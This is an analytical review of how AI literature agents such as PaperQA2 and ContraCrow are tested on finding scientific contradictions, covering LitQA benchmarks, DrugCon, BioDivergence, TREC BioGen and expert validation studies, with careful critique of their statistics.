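Figures are hard both to read and to find. GPT-5.2 answered 66.3% of the figure questions when given the image, 64.4% when given the whole paper, and 42.6% when it had to find the paper itself. Evidence against a claim may appear only in a figure or a supplementary file, and a high LitQA3 score does not show that an agent would find it there.

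White and colleagues report that the high-effort version of PaperQA3 scored highest among the systems they tested on four LABBench2 subtests, including LitQA3, and overtook GPT-5.2 Pro. This result is newer than PaperQA2's but harder to interpret because, as they note, the comparison partly measures how reliably each system's web search works, not only how well its model reasons.

*BioMedArena* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the seven LABBench2 subtests in the table above. In its set-up, four copies of a model first work separately, then share notes and vote on an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.3% overall with this set-up and research tools, compared with 51.2% without them. Wu and colleagues put the previous best at 80.0%, for Edison Scientific's high-effort agent. The gain came mainly from the subtests on tables, databases and supplementary files, so the 82.3% does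 not show how well the model did on LitQA3.

They report that models without any tools averaged between 75% and 93% on LitQA3, PatentQA and TrialQA, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Laurent and colleagues found that tools made a large difference on these same subtests, and GPT-5.4 scored only 17.6% from memory in the EMBL test. More lenient grading or unnoticed web access could explain the high scores. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the scores with tools are safer to rely on than the claim that models hardly need tools.

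### Why the questions leave out disagreement

A LitQA2 answer should ideally appear only once in the scientific literature. For LitQA3, Laurent and colleagues told question writers to make sure no other source contradicted the answer, and asked reviewers to check this too. These rules make the grading fair, because if two papers gave different answers, a system could read one of them perfectly and still be marked wrong.

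The same rules exclude questions from LitQA2 and LitQA3 that would require a system to weigh one finding against another. "Do patients with colorectal cancer live longer if their tumours contain more LEF1?" would not be allowed in LitQA3, because the 2010 and 2011 studies gave opposite answers. Any question about aspirin and heart attacks would also have been excluded during the long dispute over aspirin's benefits. Some disputed facts have probably been included anyway, since no reviewer can check every paper, and the answer key treats them as settled.

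That key records what the source paper reported, which may be wrong. Suppose the imaginary yeast study had poor controls, and deleting the gene has no effect on lifespan. A system that repeated the 19% figure would get the point, while a more careful system that noticed the poor controls and declined to answer would not. LitQA2's emphasis on recent papers makes such errors harder to catch, because other laboratories have had little time to repeat the work.

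Finding the source of a LitQA question is also easier than finding a contradiction. LitQA3's reviewers checked that each question contained enough information to lead to its source. The yeast question names the gene, the organism and the temperature, which are all good search terms, but a study that contradicts a claim may share few of the claim's terms. An agent can also stop searching once it finds the passage that answers a LitQA question, whereas if it has found no contradiction, a paper it hasn't read could still contain one.

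Contradiction detection does require some of the skill that LitQA tests. The evidence against a claim may be a single sentence in the results section of an obscure paper, and an agent that cannot find such sentences will miss many contradictions. FutureHouse described human-level performance across LAB-Bench as necessary but not sufficient for a useful scientific assistant, and roughly the same is true of high LitQA scores for contradiction detection. One LABBench2 subtest comes closer to testing whether an agent can judge evidence, since it asks why experts excluded a study from a review, but it is scored separately from LitQA3.

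Other groups have reused LitQA2, and their tests share its limits. Ai2's *Literature Understanding Benchmarks* include a version that scores agents only on finding papers likely to contain the answer. AI developers also cite LitQA2 in risk assessments. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested its model with PaperQA2 already loaded with all the LitQA2 source papers, so the model never had to search the open literature. Skarlinski and colleagues themselves rewrote LitQA2 questions as true and false statements to test ContraCrow. Each false statement conflicts with a paper, but no scientist published it as a finding.

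## Tests built from constructed or labelled contradictions

To find out how many contradictions a system misses, researchers need to know already which claims are contradicted. They can write false statements themselves, or label real claims that disagree. FutureHouse wrote false statements to test ContraCrow, which missed nearly half of them. Two projects from 2026, DrugCon and BioDivergence, labelled real claims from biomedical abstracts and the reasons they disagree.

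### ContraDetect

FutureHouse made its test set, ContraDetect, out of LitQA2. Skarlinski and colleagues dropped the deliberately unanswerable questions and split the rest at random into two groups. For one group, they gave GPT-4 Turbo each question with its correct answer and told it to write a factual statement. For the other, they gave it each question with the first wrong option, which produced a false statement. The invented yeast question from the previous section could become either of these:

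- True: "Deleting *abc1* lengthened the life of yeast cells grown in the cold by 19%."
- False: "Deleting *abc1* lengthened the life of yeast cells grown in the cold by 8%."

Each question produced only one statement. ContraCrow skipped its claim-extraction stage and passed each statement to PaperQA2 with the usual prompt to look for contradictions in the literature. If ContraCrow worked perfectly, it would find the yeast paper and flag the 8% statement but not the 19% one.

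The area under the ROC curve was 0.842, so a false statement outscored a true one about 84% of the time. At the usual threshold of 8, ContraCrow classified 73% of the statements correctly. Its precision was 88% and its false positive rate was 7%.

Skarlinski and colleagues do not state the sensitivity in their text, but it follows from these figures. When half the statements are false and half are true, the share classified correctly is the average of the sensitivity and the share of true statements left unflagged, which is 93%:

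0.73 = (sensitivity + 0.93) / 2

The sensitivity is therefore about 53%. The reported precision provides a check, since 53 / (53 + 7) is 88%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| True statements | 7 | 93 | 100 |

ContraCrow was usually right when it flagged a statement, but it missed about 47 of every 100 constructed contradictions. Its sensitivity is between 52% and 55%, allowing for rounding in the published figures.

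ContraCrow usually graded the false statements it missed higher than the true statements it left unflagged. If its grades below 8 had carried no information, the area under the curve would have been about 0.73. To reach 0.842, the missed false statements must have scored higher than the unflagged true ones roughly three quarters of the time. This would be expected if ContraCrow often failed to find the source paper and answered "lack of evidence" (5), while giving true statements one of the agreement grades. PaperQA2 declined to answer 22% of LitQA2 questions, so failed searches probably explain a good share of the misses. Skarlinski and colleagues do not break the misses down by cause.

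The 88% precision also depends on the even split. If only one claim in ten were contradicted, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of about 46%. ContraCrow flagged 6.85% of claims in 93 real papers, which is about what a 7% false positive rate would produce even if none were contradicted. But experts agreed with most of the flags they checked, so the false positive rate on ordinary claims is probably lower. LitQA2 facts are unusually specific, and a related paper with a slightly different number can look like a contradiction.

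### What a false statement lacks

ContraDetect's statement that deleting *abc1* lengthens life by 8% is invented, so it has no methods section with a dose, cell type or patient group that could explain why it differs from the 19% result. ContraDetect therefore cannot show whether ContraCrow distinguishes direct contradiction from contextual divergence, which is often the hardest part of comparing real papers.

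A false statement from ContraDetect should also have no papers supporting it, so almost anything relevant that the search finds will count against it. But when ContraCrow checks a real claim, such as the 2010 finding on LEF1 and colorectal cancer, its search can return the original study and others that agree with it, and the system has to identify the opposing papers among them.

In another respect, ContraDetect is harder than real work. The evidence for a LitQA2 fact is usually in only one paper, which ContraCrow has to find. Several papers may contradict a real claim, as they did with LEF1, and ContraCrow needs to find only one of them. Its sensitivity to published contradictions could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

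Some of the false statements may not conflict with their source papers. Suppose a question asks which gene a drug switches on, and the wrong option names another gene. A paper reporting that the drug switches on the correct one does not rule out the other unless the researchers measured both. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, measured how often this kind of problem arises when a language model writes the contradictions. Their model wrote negated versions of facts on general topics and edited documents to match, and two people checked a sample of 120. One judged 90% of the negations to be genuine contradictions, and the other 78%.

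### Statements with no evidence either way

A system that looks for contradictions also needs to recognise when the literature doesn't address a claim. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 42 statements in their own fields that, after an extensive search, they believed nobody had reported on. ContraCrow correctly graded 41 of them (98%) as "lack of evidence". This ability is also useful by itself, because scientists often want to know whether anyone has already tried an experiment.

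With only 42 statements, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 87%. The team also read ContraCrow's answers and removed any statement for which the system had found evidence. This is a sensible way to correct the labels, but it let the system's output influence which statements stayed in the test. Statements on entirely unstudied subjects may also be easier to judge than claims that have many related papers but no direct test. With those claims, a system is more likely to mistake a loosely relevant result for a contradiction.

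### DrugCon: conflicting clinical trials

Lan, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale*, avoided invented claims by starting from 224,756 abstracts of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Their system, DrugCon, uses a language model in four steps:

1. It extracts each trial's conclusion from the abstract.
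2. It links conclusions about the same drug and the same disease.
3. It decides whether the linked conclusions contradict each other.
4. It chooses reasons for the disagreement from a list of ten, such as differences in population, dose or the outcome that the trials measured.

The team built a benchmark of 542 contradictory pairs from 819 of the abstracts, annotated exhaustively so that missed pairs would count against a system. DrugCon detected contradictions with an F1 score of 0.744, higher than those of older methods based on rules, supervised training or general models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. This score implies that DrugCon found at least 59% of the contradictory pairs and that at least 59% of the pairs it flagged were real.

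That result is better than it may sound, because these are real conclusions with all their hedges and qualifications. But it isn't directly comparable with ContraCrow's results. DrugCon compares conclusions within a fixed set of trial abstracts, where the drug and disease identify which papers to compare. ContraCrow has to find the opposing paper in the open literature, for claims about anything in biology.

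DrugCon was much worse at naming the reasons for a disagreement, with an F1 of 0.482. One difficulty is that 75.5% of the pairs had more than one reason. These were the most common:

| Difference between the trials | Share of contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| Outcome measures | 64.0% |
| Populations | 51.3% |
| Dose or length of exposure | 35.6% |

Many of these pairs are probably contextual divergences, though the benchmark labels them all contradictions. If one trial of a heart drug counts deaths and another counts hospital admissions, the drug may well reduce admissions without reducing deaths. This fits the earlier manual check by Rosemblat and colleagues, which found that differences such as species and dosage explained most apparent contradictions. (Halil Kilicoglu worked on both projects.) A user who sees only DrugCon's flag would learn that two trials disagree but would often still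 have to work out why.

Neither task involves deciding which trial to believe. According to *HealthContradict*, a benchmark of conflicting health information, earlier labelled collections such as Alamri and Stevenson's cardiovascular claims lack the evidence needed to determine which claim is correct. They can therefore test whether a system detects a contradiction, but not whether it resolves one correctly.

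### BioDivergence: machine-made reasons

*BioDivergence* covers more of biology than DrugCon, including genomics, cancer and infectious disease, and its labels distinguish several kinds of disagreement. It opens with two invented claims about a laboratory threshold for deciding whether bacteria are susceptible to colistin, an antibiotic. The first is that the threshold correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units, and the second is that it misclassified 30% of resistant bacteria in a Thai study. A simple classifier would call these claims contradictory, but a good answer would explain that they involve different countries, mixes of strains and uses of the test.

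The benchmark has six labels for a pair of claims:

- direct contradiction
- contextual contradiction (its name for contextual divergence)
- apparent contradiction with too little detail to judge
- insufficient evidence
- unresolved scientific controversy
- no conflict

It also has 13 possible reasons for divergence, including population, geography, time period, study design, disease subtype and organism strain. The last of the 13 is for unknown factors.

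The developers extracted 527,907 claims from PubMed and Europe PMC abstracts. They paired claims that were similar in meaning but showed signs of disagreement, such as a negation in only one of them, and released 11,865 labelled pairs. Only the labels "no conflict" and "contextual contradiction" have enough examples for reliable scoring, so the benchmark can't yet show whether a model can tell a direct contradiction from a contextual divergence. That distinction was a main reason for building it.

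Scores on the benchmark are low. A model the developers trained on it labelled 69% of test pairs correctly, with an F1 of 0.40 on contextual contradictions. Mistral 7B, a small general model with no special training, labelled 55% correctly, with an F1 of 0.39. The trained model's F1 was 0.52 on an earlier version of the benchmark, but 94% of the test pairs in that version included an abstract that also appeared in the training data, so the model could score well partly by memorizing abstracts. The developers fixed this by splitting the data so that no abstract appears in both the training and test sets.

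A bigger problem is that language models wrote the test labels. In a pilot on 100 pairs, the developers compared simple rules with a large model, Qwen2.5 72B. The model labelled 37 pairs as contextual contradictions and the rules labelled only three, but no human experts checked which was more accurate. For the full benchmark, the developers switched to a version of the model about a tenth of the size because it was faster.

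When a model from a different family labelled some of the same pairs, the two agreed 64% of the time. That sounds respectable, but if most pairs fall into one category, two labellers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.20, which implies that the two models would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was only nine percentage points higher, out of a possible 45.

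Abrishamchian and colleagues had even less success with a similar question. They tested for direct contradiction by asking two models whether a fact and its negated version could both be true. The models agreed about 53% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05.

With labels this unreliable, an F1 of 0.40 is a poor measure of how well a model understands biology. A model loses points when it is right and the labelling model was wrong, so a much stronger model could score lower than a weak one that makes the same mistakes as the labeller. BioDivergence is more useful as a detailed list of the ways findings can differ than as a ranking of models. DrugCon's results are better evidence that models have more trouble identifying the reasons for conflicts than the conflicts themselves.

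### Why search can miss opposing papers

None of these tests of recognising contradictions shows whether a system can find opposing papers among millions. Many systems, including PaperQA2, rank passages by comparing embeddings. "The drug raises the protein" and "the drug does not raise the protein" are about the same drug and protein, so their embeddings can be nearly identical. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confusing a shared topic with agreement. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) reports that embedding-based search does worse on queries containing negation.

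Because of this similarity, a search for the first sentence may well return the second, but the search does not favor passages that contradict the claim. If 120 passages are about equally close to a claim and only one contradicts it, a system that keeps 30 passages, as PaperQA2 did, has a one-in-four chance of keeping the contradicting one.

Keyword search can match words such as "no" and "not", so it might distinguish opposing claims better than embedding models do. Abrishamchian and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of documents, one original and one edited to say the opposite. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25, a standard keyword method, scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. Two recent embedding models did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Keyword search therefore separates the two versions better, but it favours the original,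 whereas someone looking for contradictions wants the edited version.

Sahoo's team at GE HealthCare compared several search methods on 188 SciFact claims, of which 64 had contradicting abstracts. For each claim, they gave a method a score of 1 if the first correct abstract ranked first, a half if it ranked second, and so on.

| Search method | Supporting abstracts | Contradicting abstracts |
|---|---|---|
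| Keywords | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keywords and embeddings | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings, with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords, with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

These results seem to depend more on the filter than on the choice between keyword and embedding search, although Sahoo and colleagues present them as a failure of embedding search and a success for keywords. The filter keeps only sentences with one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of". The two kinds of search did about equally well on contradictions with the filter, but without it, keyword search alone did worse than keywords and embeddings combined. The filtered versions also considered more candidates, which may explain some of the gain. The very low score of 0.023 came from a version with its own complicated scoring formula, which the team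 thinks suppressed relevant results. The team also chose keywords because computing embeddings for tens of millions of abstracts would have cost too much, which is a stronger reason.

A negation filter can miss contradictions that contain no negative word. For example, the 2011 study that contradicts the LEF1 claim linked high LEF1 to shorter survival, a finding that can be stated without one. Biologists often disagree in this way, with one team reporting an increase and another a decrease.

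### The TREC BioGen results

The GE HealthCare system was an entry in the 2025 BioGen track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes the task. Each system received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions, such as one saying that meditation or an hour with a dog can lower cortisol. For each sentence, it had to search 26.8 million PubMed abstracts and return up to three new papers that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it.

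Seven teams submitted 24 runs. The organisers used the language model Llama 3.3 to grade the papers in each run, with F1 scores out of 100.

| Run | F1, supporting papers | F1, contradicting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Best at finding support | 67.7 | 4.6 |
| Best at finding contradictions | 53.4 | 15.7 |
| GE HealthCare | 53.5 | 8.6 |
| Organisers' baseline | 44.3 | 4.7 |

GE HealthCare scored 8.6 on contradictions, placing second among the teams. The result was clearly much weaker than its score of 0.750 on SciFact had suggested, although the two measures differ. SciFact was a poor guide to performance on a search of PubMed because its collection is small and most of its refuted claims are artificial.

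Experts also graded one run from each team and the baseline on ten of the questions. The baseline did best on contradictions, with a precision of 8.3% and a recall of 10%. Three of the eight runs found no contradicting paper that the experts accepted.

These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are. The sentences came from answers that experts had already curated, and for many of them the literature contains little or no contradicting evidence. One example is the statement that cannabidiol is a non-psychoactive chemical found in cannabis. Under the organisers' definition of recall, a sentence with no known contradicting paper scores zero whatever the system does, so even a perfect system could not reach 100%. The experts also judged only 244 abstracts, all chosen from what the systems had returned. Still, the best run had a precision of 8.3%, so the large majority of the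 papers it offered as contradictions were not confirmed.

The track's results also don't show whether keyword or embedding search is better. One team entered both, and its two embedding runs scored 5.1 and 3.8 on contradictions, compared with 1.9 and 2.0 for its keyword runs. The keyword runs scored far higher on supporting papers.

PaperQA2 combines the two methods, and its embeddings also include some keyword information. Its agent can also rewrite a query, for example by searching for "LEF1 poor survival" after a search for "LEF1 longer survival". No team entered PaperQA2 or ContraCrow in the track under those names, so no one has measured how much these features help in a search for contradictions.

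Better search would not solve the whole problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave four 2025 models the full text of 24 papers, so no search was needed. Most of the papers were about whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Overall, GPT-5's answers to a long questionnaire were statistically indistinguishable from those of experts, but spotting contradictions within a paper was among the models' most persistent weaknesses. The researchers could not compare the models' error rate on this task with that of experts, because a single trainee had labelled the contradictions, with checks by the team.

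## Expert review of contradictions found in published papers

Claims from real papers have no answer key, so checking a flagged contradiction requires someone qualified to read the evidence. Skarlinski and colleagues paid experts to do this in two tests. In the first, the experts read ContraCrow's reasoning and then said whether they agreed with its conclusion. In the second, they saw the same evidence as ContraCrow but not its reasoning. ContraCrow did much better in the first test, which produced the headline figures.

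### The run on 93 papers

The team picked 100 papers at random from FutureHouse's collection of biology papers, excluding sources for LitQA2. The software failed to read seven of them. ContraCrow extracted 3,180 claims from the other 93 and graded 6.85% of the claims (about 218) at 8 or higher, the threshold for a contradiction. The average was 2.34 contradictions per paper, with a standard deviation of 1.99.

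Five experts then checked 100 of the flagged claims, half with a grade of 8 and half with a grade of 9 or 10.

| Grade | Share of all claims | Approximate number | Checked by experts | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.89% | 92 | 50 | 70% |
| 9 or 10 | 3.96% | 126 | 50 | 70% |

Each expert received 20 claims that no other expert saw. Each claim came with its source passage, some background on terms and abbreviations, ContraCrow's reasoning, and up to ten passages cited in that reasoning. The experts said separately whether they agreed with the reasoning and with the conclusion, but the team analysed only their answers on the conclusion. They agreed with the conclusion for 70 of the 100 claims. Multiplying the 2.34 contradictions ContraCrow found per paper by 0.70 gives the reported 1.64 validated contradictions per paper.

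With a sample of 100, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 79%. Skarlinski and colleagues report that the result is highly significant (p = 0.0001), but this p-value is consistent with a test against an even split. It shows that the experts agreed more often than not, but not whether they would have agreed as often without seeing the reasoning.

Claims with a grade of 9 or 10 were no more likely to be confirmed than claims with an 8. The groups are too small to rule out a difference of up to about 18 percentage points, so higher grades might still be somewhat more reliable. But on this evidence, raising the threshold to 9 would have discarded about 92 of the 218 flags without changing detection precision.

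The paper also gives an F1 score of 0.82 for this test, which sounds better than 70%. F1 combines precision with sensitivity. The experts in this test saw only flagged claims, so a missed contradiction could not appear in the data, and sensitivity was automatically 1:

F1 = (2 × 0.70 × 1) / (0.70 + 1) = 0.82

A system whose flags were wrong half the time would get an F1 of 0.67 by the same method. If ContraCrow's sensitivity on real papers were the 53% implied by its ContraDetect results, its F1 would be about 0.60. The F1 of 0.82 therefore provides no information beyond the 70% figure.

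### What the experts were asked to judge

Experts were instructed to rely on the claim and the passages provided and to avoid "deep-diving" into the papers. This kept the work manageable but made contextual divergence hard to spot when the passages left out a dose or another condition.

The claims have a similar problem. A language model wrote them, and the instructions warn that some might not be supported by their source passage, for example because the model had mixed up two gene names. Experts could mark a claim as unsupported, too vague, or not really a claim, but the team asked them to evaluate every claim anyway. Some of the 70 confirmed contradictions may therefore be contradictions of claims that the original scientists would not have accepted as their findings. The paper does not report how many claims the experts marked as faulty.

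The team told experts not to judge truth or quality, so an expert who thought the opposing study was badly designed was still supposed to record a contradiction. This rule was sensible for a test of detection, but it meant that nobody recorded which side was better supported, so the study doesn't help with deciding between conflicting papers.

In an example from the paper's introduction, ContraCrow found a conflict over a variant of the gene ZNF804A. One paper stated that the variant has a positive effect on brain structure in people with schizophrenia, and another linked its effects on the brain's outer layer to a greater risk of the disease. Skarlinski and colleagues call the opposing paper "a later publication", but it is dated 2015 in their reference list, and the original claim appears to come from a 2019 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). A reader who assumed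 that the opposing paper had corrected the original would have the order backwards. The 2015 study also looked at patients in their first episode who had not taken medication, so the two results may not directly conflict. Deciding which to believe would require checking which studies the meta-analysis pooled and how their patients differed.

### The blind test

Skarlinski and colleagues worried that ContraCrow's reasoning might sway the experts who read it, so they ran a second test with 30 claims. At least two of five experts judged each claim. The experts saw all the passages ContraCrow had considered, up to 15 per claim, but not its reasoning. They graded each claim on the verbal scale and also answered yes or no when asked whether the passages contradicted it.

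ContraCrow had flagged 20 of the 30 claims, half with a grade of 8 and half with a 9. The other ten claims had grades between 0 and 3, indicating that the literature agreed with them. None of the 30 had a borderline grade of 4 to 7, which should have made agreement easier.

Pairs of experts gave the same yes-or-no answer 75.5% of the time on average, while an expert and ContraCrow agreed 60.4% of the time. The team reports this gap as statistically significant (p = 0.015), but that is probably too optimistic. The 75.5% is an average over ten pairings of only five people, so each expert's habits affect four of the ten, and the sample of claims is also small. It is believable that experts agree with each other more often than with ContraCrow, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

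ContraCrow flagged two thirds of the claims, so an expert who answered "yes" to every claim would have agreed with it about 67% of the time, more than the 60.4% observed.

This result also gives a rough idea of how many flags the experts confirmed without seeing the reasoning. The paper reports only overall agreement, which mixes flagged and unflagged claims. If each expert saw them in the same two-to-one ratio, then:

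0.604 = (2/3 × share of flagged claims confirmed) + (1/3 × share of unflagged claims cleared)

| Unflagged claims that experts also judged uncontradicted | Flagged claims that experts confirmed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 41% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 41% | 70% |

The 70% from the first test would hold here only if the experts found contradictions in about six of the ten claims that ContraCrow graded as agreeing with the literature. That would mean ContraCrow misses many contradictions in passages it has already retrieved. It seems more likely that the experts found no contradictions in most of those ten claims and confirmed about 40% to 50% of the flagged ones.

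The blind test was biased against ContraCrow. For each claim, experts had to read fifteen passages of up to 7,000 characters, or up to roughly 17,000 words in total. One expert who had also taken many of FutureHouse's other tests said, unprompted, that this was the hardest. An expert could easily miss one conflicting sentence in that much text, and the miss would count as an error by ContraCrow. The first test had the opposite bias, because experts were given the relevant passages along with an argument for seeing a contradiction in them. The true precision of the flags probably lies between the two results.

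The experts gave different answers on about one claim in four after reading the same passages, which limits what "validated" can mean. Their grades for a single claim typically differed by a point or two on the scale, and the average correlation between two experts' grades was 0.58. The instructions included no worked examples and no practice round, so some of this disagreement may come from different ideas of what counts as a contradiction. In the first test, only one expert saw each claim, and a second opinion might have reversed many of the 100 verdicts.

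### Is overconfidence the explanation?

After comparing the grades on the 30 claims, Skarlinski and colleagues speculate that ContraCrow agreed less with the experts mainly because it was overconfident. They suggest that it gives a strong grade where an expert reading the same passages would choose one closer to the middle, such as "possibly a contradiction" or "nuanced contradiction".

The 70% confirmation rate for both low and high grades is consistent with poor calibration, since a well-calibrated system should be right more often when it expresses more confidence. But a grade of 9 on ContraCrow's scale means "strong contradiction", which could describe either how sharply two findings conflict or how confident the model is that they conflict at all. Sharp conflicts should usually be easier to confirm, so the equal rates are still a bad sign, though they aren't a clean test of the model's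 confidence.

The first test suggests that a stricter threshold would not fix the problem, and therefore that ContraCrow does not simply grade everything a point or two too high. The model may instead often misjudge whether a difference in context matters, with equal confidence whether it overrates or underrates the difference. Testing this would require the experts' reasons for rejecting each flag. The form for the first test had an optional space for an explanation, but the paper does not analyse what the experts wrote.

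### How many of the flags should have been false

The 7% false positive rate from ContraDetect gives another check on the 70%. At that rate, the 3,180 ordinary claims would have produced about 223 false flags, slightly more than the 218 flags ContraCrow raised in total.

The experts' verdicts imply a much lower false positive rate, about 2%. If 70% of the 218 flags are real, about 65 of the roughly 3,000 uncontradicted claims were wrongly flagged.

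Part of the difference could be chance. ContraDetect had at most 124 true statements, so 7% is eight or nine of them, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 13%. Even at 3%, around 90 of the 218 flags (about 41%) would be false, whereas the experts rejected 30%. The two results are just about compatible if, by chance, ContraDetect overestimated ContraCrow's false positives and the expert sample underestimated them.

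Ordinary claims may also be easier to confirm than the obscure details in LitQA2, because several papers often support a general statement about a well-studied gene. This probably explains some of the gap.

The experts in the first test may instead have agreed too readily. If they would have confirmed only 41% to 51% of flags without the reasoning, as the blind test suggests, the false positive rate on real papers was around 4%, which fits well with ContraDetect. The blind test and ContraDetect separately suggest a precision below 70%, so the reasoning probably did influence the experts. The team could have measured this influence directly by including some unflagged claims in the first test, each with an equally fluent argument that the literature contradicted it.

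### Whether 1.64 is a lower bound

Skarlinski and colleagues describe 1.64 as a lower bound on the number of contradictions per biology paper that human experts would confirm. They argue that ContraCrow finds only some contradictions because it cannot read every paper, it discards claims that score badly for quality, and it missed nearly half of the false statements in ContraDetect. If it also catches 53% of real contradictions, the true number would be about 3.1 per paper.

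The figure of 1.64 validated contradictions per paper is the middle of a range, not a lower bound, which the true number would be very unlikely to fall below. Even if the experts' verdicts are accepted as correct, sampling error in the number of flags and in the confirmation rate gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.0. The confirmation rates suggested by the blind test reduce the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2.

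These errors partly cancel out. Correcting 1.0 to 1.2 contradictions per paper for a sensitivity of 53% gives about 1.8 to 2.3. The true figure may well be above 1.64, but the sensitivity comes from an artificial test, and the expert review alone does not establish that the figure is this high.

The experts were told that several claims may come from one passage and repeat each other, so a single disagreement between two papers can be counted two or three times in the 1.64 figure. That figure also includes conflicts that disappear once a reader knows the dose or the patient group. Judging by the manual check by Rosemblat and colleagues, these could be a large share of the total.

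*BioDivergence* also suggests that few apparent disagreements are direct contradictions, though its labels were machine-made and may be unreliable. In an earlier version of its test set, about 71% of the pairs were labeled "no conflict", even though the developers had picked them for signs of disagreement, and only seven were labeled direct contradictions. The number of direct contradictions per paper could therefore be far below 1.64.

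It is also unclear how far the figure applies beyond FutureHouse's collection, because the papers that one organisation could obtain and wanted to read may not be typical of biology.

Counting sentences in which scientists say they disagree with a paper they cite would avoid some of these problems, because the scientists themselves have decided that the results conflict. But this count would miss conflicts that nobody noticed, which systems like ContraCrow are meant to find, and conflicts that scientists noticed but chose not to mention. Findings could therefore conflict often even if scientists rarely express disagreement when they cite papers.

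### Contradictions inside a single paper

The experts in the blind test had to read a lot of text, and long texts are also hard for language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the study of papers on a possible breast cancer virus, four models looked for contradictions within each of 24 papers. A trainee scientist had found 13. The team first gave the models the full papers, then only the passages, figures or tables that contained the 13 contradictions.

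| Model | Found in full papers (of 13) | Found in isolated passages (of 13) | Extra contradictions found in full papers | False contradictions in full papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | No result | 3 | 1 |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing in the second test because of technical limits on its use.)

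GPT-5 recognised 12 of the 13 contradictions when it was shown them directly, up from one before. One of the 13 required reading an image of an electrophoresis gel, which biologists use to separate molecules by size. The only contradiction that every model missed was an inconsistency about which mice the researchers had used.

The full-paper score understates GPT-5's performance because the trainee's list of contradictions was incomplete. GPT-5 found five real contradictions that the trainee had missed, so six of the eight it reported were real. That is a respectable precision, but GPT-5 found only about a third of the 18 or more contradictions now known, while the trainee found 13, a little over 70%.

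The models probably use long texts less thoroughly than short ones, a problem the researchers call "context rot". The researchers also blame limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but that can't be the literal cause, since they chose models with room for a whole paper and all the questions. Two features of the tests probably contributed too. In the full-paper runs, the question about contradictions was one of 77 that the model had to answer together. In the second test, every passage contained a contradiction, so being shown a short extract hinted that something in it was wrong. Without passages free of contradictions for comparison, nobody can tell how many false alarms the models would have raised.

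The result supports ContraCrow's approach of reading papers in short passages. In this study, however, a person who already knew the answer chose which passages to compare, and that choice is most of the work in a search of the whole literature.

The contradictions were also simpler. A number in a table that doesn't match the text is an error whatever the dose or tissue, because both describe the same experiment. Two laboratories that report different results, however, may both be right if their doses or tissues differed. GPT-5's result of 12 of 13 is therefore good evidence that it can spot inconsistencies, but little evidence of whether it can tell a direct contradiction from a contextual divergence.

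*Beyond Imitation* (2026) also tests AI systems on contradictions within single papers, as part of a benchmark for peer review. Its own system, MLR, was on average over 20% more accurate than earlier automated reviewers, even when MLR wrote one review and the others wrote three or four. MLR runs on Anthropic's Claude models and the others run on versions of OpenAI's GPT, so part of the gain may come from the choice of model rather than the design. The scoring counts a contradiction as found if any of a system's reviews mentions it, and does not count false alarms.

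### Checking the answers to Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, designed so that the best AI models available when it was made would fail. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that in July 2025 FutureHouse checked the exam's official answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an agent based on PaperQA2. Published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a slightly lower figure for the contradicted answers and adds that the exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

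This work was useful because it found a serious problem in a widely used test and because the "nuanced" category separated uncertain cases from clear errors, unlike the yes-or-no verdicts on ContraCrow's flags.

The 30% figure is still weak evidence of how often ordinary scientific claims are contradicted. An exam that keeps the questions AI models get wrong tends to collect questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. Ríos also attributes the high error rate to how the questions were selected. The agent and the experts worked together, so the published percentages don't show how often the agent would have been right without them.

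Scale AI, which helped create the exam, did its own review and found a lower error rate of 18%, according to a September 2025 update to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Scale AI had a reason to prefer a low number, and FutureHouse had a reason to show that its agent could find errors. The two reviews may also have covered different questions or used different standards. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later project to check and correct the exam, left some questions in a "disputed" set for others to resolve. Exam answers are shorter and more precise than most claims in biology papers. If specialists cannot settle all the exam answers, a single expert's verdict on a ContraCrow flag deserves some caution.

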